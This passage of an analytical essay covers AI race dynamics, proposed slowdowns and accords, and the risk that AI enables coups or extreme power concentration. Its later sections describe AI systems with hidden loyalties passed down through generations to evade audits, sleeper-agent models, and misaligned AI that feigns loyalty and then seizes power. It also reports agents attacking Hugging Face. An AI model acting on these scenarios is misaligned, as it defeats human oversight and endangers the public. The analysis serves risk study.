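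In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

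Amodei proposes three steps, though he does not insist on their order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises, as some bank supervisors do from inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what its competitors do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it.

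His proposal would slow every developer but not make them equal. He hopes to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead, whereas Plan A deliberately lets followers catch up. His proposal therefore does more to address loss of control than power concentration. It also gives China less reason to join, since Plan A appeals to Beijing mainly because the race would end in a tie.

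Kokotajlo has moved closer to Amodei on where to start. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, he now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies, which would slow China too, and then invite China to match the rules. One possible rule would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development.

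### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump ordered government agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence.

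Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, paying attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

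For now, the accord has no legal force or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The economist Li Gan writes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that companies don't have to publish the results.

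The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. The accord fits the fourth option only because competitors make the same promises and remain separate. Better audits might still catch dangerous faults, and a later law could combine these audits with a limit on speed.

Cooperation with China has gone no further. Four days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had ended a summit where they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for humans to keep control of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that these results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. For the incident channel to work,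 both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Plan A would require both countries to open their data centres to each other's inspectors within about three years.

### Hidden chips, better methods and broken treaties

If inspectors find 98.5 per cent of a country's existing chips, a secret project could use only the 1.5 per cent that stay hidden. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb for computing power, it would work at about an eighth of the speed of a project with all the chips. An intelligence explosion that took 18 months with all the chips would take about twelve years with the hidden ones.

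This is consistent with AI Futures' estimate of more than a decade, which Alexander reports. The agreement is weak evidence, because the rule of thumb and the estimate come from the same group. Its members admit in *Additional research for Plan A* that they had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that algorithms stay the same. If they became twice as efficient every year, the hidden chips could do after six years what the country's whole stock could do at the start. In the scenario, AI therefore advances mainly through more computing power in inspected data centres, while governments try to slow improvements in algorithms. But the plan also requires companies to publish their discoveries, which the staff of a secret project can read.

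Some critics think this flaw could be fatal. Researchers who share ideas freely may find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres could not prevent that. These critics would let only people with security clearances see advanced research, and would station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Defenders of Plan A answer that both governments would then know of any such method, and each could use it in secret. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge companies' claims about safety.

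That is a good objection to secrecy, but it does not make openness safe, because publishing the method would give it to everyone. Some defenders also expect most algorithmic progress to require large computers, which inspectors can monitor. If they are wrong, neither openness nor secrecy would preserve the deal for long.

Agreements can also end for ordinary political reasons. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that the world should finish the work it needs the AI deal for within a decade or two. This is sensible if the deal is fragile, but a deadline for alignment research brings back some of the haste the deal is meant to remove.

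The scenario acknowledges that the deal could fail even if monitoring worked perfectly. Regulators might defer to the companies they oversee, or officials might approve a risky system because they want it to succeed. A leader might exceed the ceiling and dare the rest of the world to respond. Inspectors can report a violation, but governments must be willing to act on it even when their own economies depend on AI. If the deal collapsed and the data centres survived, the race would restart with dozens of companies near the frontier instead of a few.

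### Who would enforce the limit

Any body strong enough to stop every developer is a trusted group. In Plan A, it consists of two governments, which decide how capable AI may become, who may buy chips and which data centres may operate. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. He thinks their participation is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Friedman replies that expecting worldwide participation to be easy assumes away another set of political conflicts.

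The best argument for this arrangement is that the enforcers can forbid dangerous AI but would struggle to build it in secret, because each government inspects the other. Everyone can use the permitted models, so a leader who tried to seize power would face opponents with equally capable AI. This protects people better than a single project would, but the protection would weaken if Washington and Beijing cooperated too closely, for instance by exempting their own armed forces from the ceiling.

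Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. Most people would hardly notice inspections of giant data centres, but if a university's computers could train a dangerous system, inspectors would have to search far more places. Alexander admits that completely halting improvements in chips and algorithms could require measures that look authoritarian, and he counts this as a reason not to wait too long. A very long halt would give safety researchers more time but would probably also give enforcers more power. Someone who fears both unaligned AI and concentrated power has reason to prefer Plan A's shorter limit, but only if a few years of work with expert-level AI are enough to solve alignment.

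## Does competition make developers less safe?

A handover to a trusted group, a merger of developers and a shared limit on progress are all meant to reduce developers' fear that a rival will build advanced AI first. If that fear does little to make developers careless, a handover would concentrate power for very little gain. Formal models disagree about when competition makes developers less safe, the experiments are recent and small, and company conduct is open to several interpretations. Most people in the debate nevertheless assume that competition makes developers less safe.

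### How a lead buys safety

Later work usually starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because precautions take time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.2 therefore has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster is equally bad for every team.

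A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much each team minds another winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers defeat as bad as disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means that defeat is 40 per cent as bad as disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021).

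Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are. Let s be the leader's safety, Δ its lead over the second team, and e the enmity between teams. The leader succeeds with probability s, so letting it win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. The second team can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Overtaking is better for it if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake, up to a maximum of 1.

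If the two best teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the lead is 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The second team would then have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win, so winning would be worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has nothing to gain from overtaking.

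More teams usually mean smaller leads. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Two teams divide that range into three gaps that are equal on average, so the expected lead is a third of the range. Five teams divide it into six gaps, and the expected lead shrinks to a sixth. The formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive then gives these risks:

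| Number of teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 60% |

With an enmity of 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 83 to 67 per cent. Keeping all five teams but reducing enmity to 0.4 lowers it to 60 per cent. In this model, making defeat less painful can reduce the risk more than a large merger does.

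Bova and colleagues study one way to do that, a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If companies valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of 60 per cent would have the same effect on safety as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.4. The pledge would be difficult to enforce, since the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

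### What a lone developer would do

Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse a race with only one team, which is the case a handover would create. Their payoffs imply that a lone team would choose full safety, because precautions would only slow it down and it has no rivals. This result follows from how they set up the model, so it isn't evidence that a real lone developer would be safe. They leave out other pressures to hurry, such as impatient investors or a president who wants results before the next election. They also assume that the team knows how to be perfectly safe if it takes enough time, whereas a real developer might not know how to align its system, or might wrongly believe that it had already done so.

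A national merger would also leave foreign rivals in place. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.65 and an enmity of 0.4 towards each other, while a Chinese developer has a capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 towards both. By the same reasoning, the American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. If the two Americans merge without becoming more capable, the Chinese developer limits it to 0.2/1, or 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls only from 87.5 to 80 per cent. If merging raised their capability to 0.9, safety would be 0.4, so much of the benefit depends on whether merging makes the developers faster.

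Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1 know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 67 per cent when both teams' capabilities are public, because a team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Extra competitors can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

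The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. Real companies can speed up or slow down every month, so the model's apparent support for secrecy may not apply to them.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI whenever they like. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the most capable AI. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time, and the risk may grow as AI gets further ahead of safety research. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

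Whether companies race depends on how risky racing is. If the risk is low, they race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research can last. If the risk is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable but permanent racing is not, because the leader would gain by slowing down briefly, even if its rival never did. At intermediate risk, both are stable, because each company will do what it expects the other to do.

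Racing is the only stable outcome if the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing is unstable if the risk is above (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Two equally advanced companies would each earn 0.40 if both kept pace with safety research and about 0.34 if both raced (as multiples of their initial rate of profit). But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and resumes racing once the rival has caught up, earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. This small loss is enough to keep both companies racing, even though both would earn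 more if neither did.

In that middle range, a merger would stop the race, but so would anything that convinced each company the other would slow down. Faster safety research also helps, because companies then give up less growth by holding back. Patience helps too, because the worst risks of a race come late.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. Suppose safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and a company needs six months to find out what its rival is doing internally. By then, a rival that cheats has gained a lead worth three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies hold back only if such delays are short enough. The delays are realistic, since Anthropic already uses models internally before it releases them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as METR has done at Anthropic, could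 shorten these delays.

Their model is more realistic than the older one on this point, because real companies can respond to what they learn. But it makes other assumptions that are optimistic. Both companies can see the exact level of capability that safety research can handle, and safety research advances at the same rate however little they spend on it.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

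A merger would end the contest between developers, but they would still want profits sooner rather than later. Gan tries to work out how much each motive for hurrying matters. In the model, companies divide their computing power among research, safety and customers, and a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all of them. The companies have three reasons to hurry: they prefer earlier profits (discounting), each ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause the others (the shared hazard), and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize (the contest).

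Gan measures these motives by how much risk reduction a company would demand for one more month of delay. With three companies racing, each demands a cut of 8.3 points in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of those points, the shared hazard for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint value, a cut of only 0.25 points would justify the delay.

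The table shows how this affects the period between when AI automates programming for AI research and when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Computing power used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
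| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last two research shares are tiny, but they eventually support a lot of research because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves. But the two motives multiply each other, so the contest's share of the reduction depends on which motive is removed first. If companies first start to count everyone's losses, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75, that average falls to 44 per cent, and the shared hazard matters more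 than the contest.

These figures cannot show that the contest is so strong, because Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research and then chooses a contest strong enough to make them do so. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from AI Futures, whose members already favour slowing down. The calculation is more useful for showing that if companies race that fast despite such great danger, neither impatience nor indifference to other companies' losses can explain it without a strong contest.

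A single company would have no rivals to beat and nobody else's losses to ignore, so by Gan's formula it would choose the same pace as three companies under a common rule. This matters more to the debate about handovers than any of the percentages. The merger and the rule are equally safe by that formula, but only the merger puts all the most capable AI in one organisation. Gan's ideal version of open source, in which every company publishes its discoveries at once, has the same effect on speed because nobody can get ahead. In practice, publication is delayed, and foreign rivals can read the discoveries too.

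Partial measures reduce the risk much less than the common rule does. If only one company adopts the rule's slow pace, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This achieves about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring. If all three instead raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls only to 54 per cent, because they feel safer and put 75 per cent into research.

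*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the industry among more companies makes it more dangerous. In its model, the industry's total resources are fixed, and splitting them among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

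Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that limiting computing power can backfire when there are few companies, because a company with more resources can pursue both speed and safety. They also conclude that a company that credibly commits to caution may persuade its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down in response to a small step toward caution only if the prize is large, and speed up if the prize is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a role for a cautious public project that competes with private companies, which would add a developer instead of removing one.

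All these models assume that precautions slow a developer down and win it no customers. That seems right for a long pause before training a more capable system. It is less true of work that makes a product reliable, which customers will pay for. Competition could therefore improve the kinds of safety that buyers notice while weakening precautions against rare disasters. A model that uses a single number for safety can't represent both effects.

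### When the racers are states

States may find it harder than companies to hold back, since no government can regulate them all and they could lose more than market share if defeated. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers a state that expects its rival to deploy AGI regardless of what the state does, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. The state faces the same risk whether it waits or deploys first, but it can win only by deploying first. Because the expected harm is the same either way, making the catastrophe ten times worse would not give the state a reason to wait.

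Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy AGI despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters would not deter the racers either, because the prize for winning would remain. The remedies are to make developers liable for the harm they cause or to make the winner share the prize, which works for much the same reason as a windfall clause.

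The cancellation holds only if waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If one state's restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 25 per cent, perhaps because its rival felt less hurried, a bad enough catastrophe would outweigh any prize. Tan's model describes a race already under way, in which a state can assume its rival will hurry. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose before the race begins. There, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. The two models therefore differ more in their assumption about whether a state can still influence its rival than in their mathematics.

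*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both pause out of self-interest if they both consider loss of control terrible enough, and both race if neither does. At some levels of concern in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. At others, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

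Racing is most tempting when the two states are almost level, because cutting corners on safety is then most likely to change who wins. This is a problem for Plan A, which deliberately lets the followers catch up. Inspections would have to provide the security that a leader otherwise gets from being ahead. A pause is easier to sustain if the prize for winning is smaller, or if there is some doubt that anyone can build superintelligence.

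Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite expert statements and opinion polls, including one from 2023 in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But their model depends on what governments believe, and Trump has dismissed such warnings.

### People in a laboratory race

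*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each could see the other's previous choice, earnings, risk and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

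The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the player's choices that were unsafe. For a player who had made only unsafe choices, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 units. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize and could expect to earn about 99 units, even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. If both always chose unsafe development at that level of risk, each could expect about 7. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, each could expect about 61, slightly more than if both played safe. Only the groups with the higher risks therefore faced a serious dilemma.

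The analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. They had also expected people who liked gambling to make more unsafe choices, but found no evidence for that.

They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. When a player had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just made one. Players also seemed to take fewer risks when they were ahead. Despite the title of the study, the evidence for this is weak, since the result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another.

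The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, which is also how safety declines in the formal models. It cannot show that competition causes carelessness, because every participant had a rival and nobody played alone, in a merged team or under a common rule. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe from advanced AI would hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits and describe the patterns they found as associations rather than proof of cause.

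### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). How the models play could matter if companies let AI agents make more of their decisions. The researchers recorded 60 players for each of seven models and compared the players' first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
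|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People used a wide range of strategies, while most of the models kept to a few, a difference the averages don't show. Almost all the Claude players, for example, followed one of two patterns, and in both patterns the two sides played safe in the first round.

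Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, contrary to what the simplest models of companies predict. Instructions made a much bigger difference than position in the race. While leading, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 6 per cent of the time when the prompt described its executive as very cautious, and 63 per cent of the time when it described a keen gambler. Among players with the same description, the rates for those in front and those at the back differed by at most 13 percentage points. There is little reason to assume that real companies behave this way, but if they did, who ran them would matter more than how many there were.

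It is also unclear how well the players understood the game. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the results depended on which letter meant safe. The seven models in the table may well be better at this. Even so, their choices show how they respond to a particular prompt and are not a forecast of how AI agents would run a company.

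### What the companies have done

Anthropic's 2024 safety policy included an exception for competitive pressure, and in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Seven months later, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. One would expect this from a company that wanted to go more slowly but feared its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer the same explanation for why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. A rule for the whole industry would let them be careful without falling behind.

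Anthropic's change of policy also has less flattering possible explanations. A pause is expensive even without competitors, because investors are waiting for returns, and a company could also blame its rivals for breaking a promise it no longer wanted to keep. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies. This one case can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done with a two-year lead.

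Anthropic has unconditionally promised access for outside evaluators. Such access takes some staff time but need not delay the next model by much, whereas a pause delays it by definition. If competition mainly erodes precautions that cause delays, we would expect a company to keep a promise of access and abandon a promise to pause. Two promises from one company are very little evidence for this, though.

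Tan also cites the 2024 resignations of prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. They were well placed to see that their employer was hurrying, but had no special insight into whether it would have hurried without competitors, since a company with a monopoly also wants revenue.

### What would show that merging helps

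An experiment could test the claim much more directly than the 2026 experiments did. Researchers would randomly assign people to develop a technology alone, against rivals, in a merged team, or against rivals under a common speed limit. A disaster would cost every participant money, not only the one who caused it. The lone developers would need some reason to hurry, such as a prize that shrank with time. Otherwise the design would predetermine the result, as it did in the original model. If the lone developers took nearly as many risks as the competitors, rivalry would not be the main problem. If the speed limit reduced risk-taking as much as the merger did, supporters of merging would need a reason other than the race.

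Company records would be better evidence than a game. If competition erodes safety, companies should test a model for less time after a rival catches up and for longer when their lead grows. The effect of a growing lead is more important for a handover, because a trusted group would have a very large lead. Finding that companies with a comfortable lead test for longer would strengthen the case for removing their rivals. If they instead use the lead to get further ahead, that would suggest a group without rivals might hurry too.

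If two developers merged, researchers could check whether the new company spent a larger share of its computing power on safety than the two had before, and whether it delayed more models that failed a test. They would have to compare models of similar capability, and compare the merged company with companies that had stayed separate under the same regulations. Counting reported accidents would not be enough, because a merged developer would have fewer competitors looking for its faults. Evaluators with the access that Anthropic has promised could start collecting most of these figures now, but the companies would also have to let them publish the results.

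## Would a trusted group take power or keep it?

Even if ending the race made developers more careful, it would leave one group with the only very capable AI. That group might use it to seize power, or refuse to give back power that others had lent it for an emergency. It might also end up governing without having planned to. The danger depends on the group's motives and on whether outsiders could still stop it.

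### Why rulers have needed other people

Power is unequal today, but nobody comes close to holding all of it. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce something to tax. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay for his policy team's blog at OpenAI, Dean Ball argues that political power has always rested on this kind of cooperation, and that AI may end the need for it. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could replace much of the civil service, and data centres could supply the revenue. Elections might continue throughout, so people watching for a leader to cancel one could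 miss the change.

A coup is hard largely because its leader needs so many accomplices. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* notes that scholars model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. An officer has good reason to report a plot that seems likely to fail, but may join if it seems likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 13 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all keep quiet is about 82 per cent, even if the AI is no cleverer than the people it replaces.

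Democracies are especially exposed to this change. Autocrats often protect themselves by setting one armed force against another, while democracies rely more on legitimacy, professional norms and the many officials who can block a decision. Legitimacy works partly by shaping what officers expect of each other. When nearly every officer considers the elected president lawful, each expects the others to side with the president against a plotter. All of these defences depend on the plotter needing many people to cooperate.

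### How AI could replace them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a state if it surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. No system was close to that level in April 2025, but some experts now think the gap is smaller. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, warned in November 2026 that a swarm of AI agents outside human control could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If he is right, agents that obeyed a small group could presumably do the same.

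One way to take over is to build an AI workforce loyal to a single person. Forethought does not expect this by default, since many people will press for AI that puts the law above its boss, particularly in armies. But a series of ordinary decisions could still lead there. In one example, a government facing a foreign threat buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but do not make clear which comes first. The robots will therefore carry out an illegal order in some situations, even though nobody was planning a coup when the makers wrote the specification.

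After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could also use AI to replace accomplices soon after the coup, which ought to make people hesitate to help.

Secret loyalties need even fewer accomplices. A chief executive whose AI systems do all the research could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him without anyone else knowing. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually an army could buy systems that passed its security tests and later took part in a coup. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Keeping a loyalty hidden through several generations and repeated audits would be much harder, but the auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

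A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Since each copy would work around the clock, that would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. Such a workforce could design weapons without any human engineers to raise the alarm, or hack into robots the army already owned. It could also help an elected leader find legal loopholes and write propaganda. People plotting a coup would not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

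Exclusive access matters most in a debate about handovers because a handover creates it. Loyal AI soldiers and officials become possible only after the state installs AI in its institutions, and a secret loyalty requires somebody to tamper with training. A trusted group would have exclusive access from the start and could use it to obtain the other two, for example by asking which AI systems would support a coup, or by hiding a loyalty too well for outsiders to find.

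Forethought considers the danger of a coup significantly higher when a single project leads the field, and advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. It still sees a serious danger with several equally capable companies, since executives or senior officials could misuse their positions in any of them. A coup could also happen with a misaligned system, which might pretend to be loyal, help somebody seize power, and later take it for itself.

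### From one country to the world

If one country were far enough ahead in AI, whoever seized its government might be able to dominate every other state. But an AI project could reach the same position without a coup and without anyone wanting to rule. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, making the decisions of a world government whatever its official status.

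If alignment is possible, the project has to decide what values and rules its AI should follow, and who may settle unclear cases or change the rules. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which would then control the AI and, through it, every system the AI went on to build.

If an intelligence explosion follows, the project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Unless other states acted fast, the project would decide what happened next. It could return power to others, for example by publishing its models or giving them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to.

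A board whose members wanted only to sell useful AI and stay out of politics would still face this problem. They would have to decide whether to let a hostile state build a rival superintelligence, and whether to give their own government a defence against nuclear missiles. Refusing to intervene would affect the balance of power as much as intervening would.

Forethought presents the argument as unfinished and lists less dramatic possibilities, including one in which progress slows, competitors catch up and existing governments cope. For a project to become a world government, the intelligence explosion would have to be fast, last a long time, and need little from anyone outside the project. If the project depended on foreign suppliers, other countries could withhold parts for making chips until it gave them the model weights. They could also threaten war. A private company is the least likely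 to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more physical force, can monitor it, and can take it over.

### The estimates of November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, gives the most explicit estimates of these dangers. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what the people in control of it intend.

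The essay divides the danger into routes and gives each a probability. Routes involving a head of government account for most of the total probability. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an alliance between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company.

Routes involving company leaders add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The main reason the figure is not higher is that a company would have to get past its own government, which could see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Any company has less than 1 per cent of the world's income, while the American economy has about a quarter. But the government could fail to stop the company if officials did not understand what they saw. A government that relied on a company's AI to run its security services might notice very late that the AI had a secret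 loyalty. The government would also not be an obstacle if the president were the company's ally.

The figures are partly nonplus's gut estimates and partly the results of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a route into steps makes the reasoning easier to check but adds no data, and small changes to each step's probability can change the total a lot. If a route requires three steps and each has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the total probability is 12.5 per cent, but at 60 per cent per step it is almost 22 per cent. The essay gives wide ranges, and its ranking of the routes deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

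The overall probability also depends on the two assumptions. Christiano thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry a roughly even chance of an AI takeover. If superintelligence were certain to arrive this century but alignment had only an even chance of success, the 23 per cent would contribute about 12 percentage points to the overall probability. That figure excludes coups in which misaligned AI first helps a human take power.

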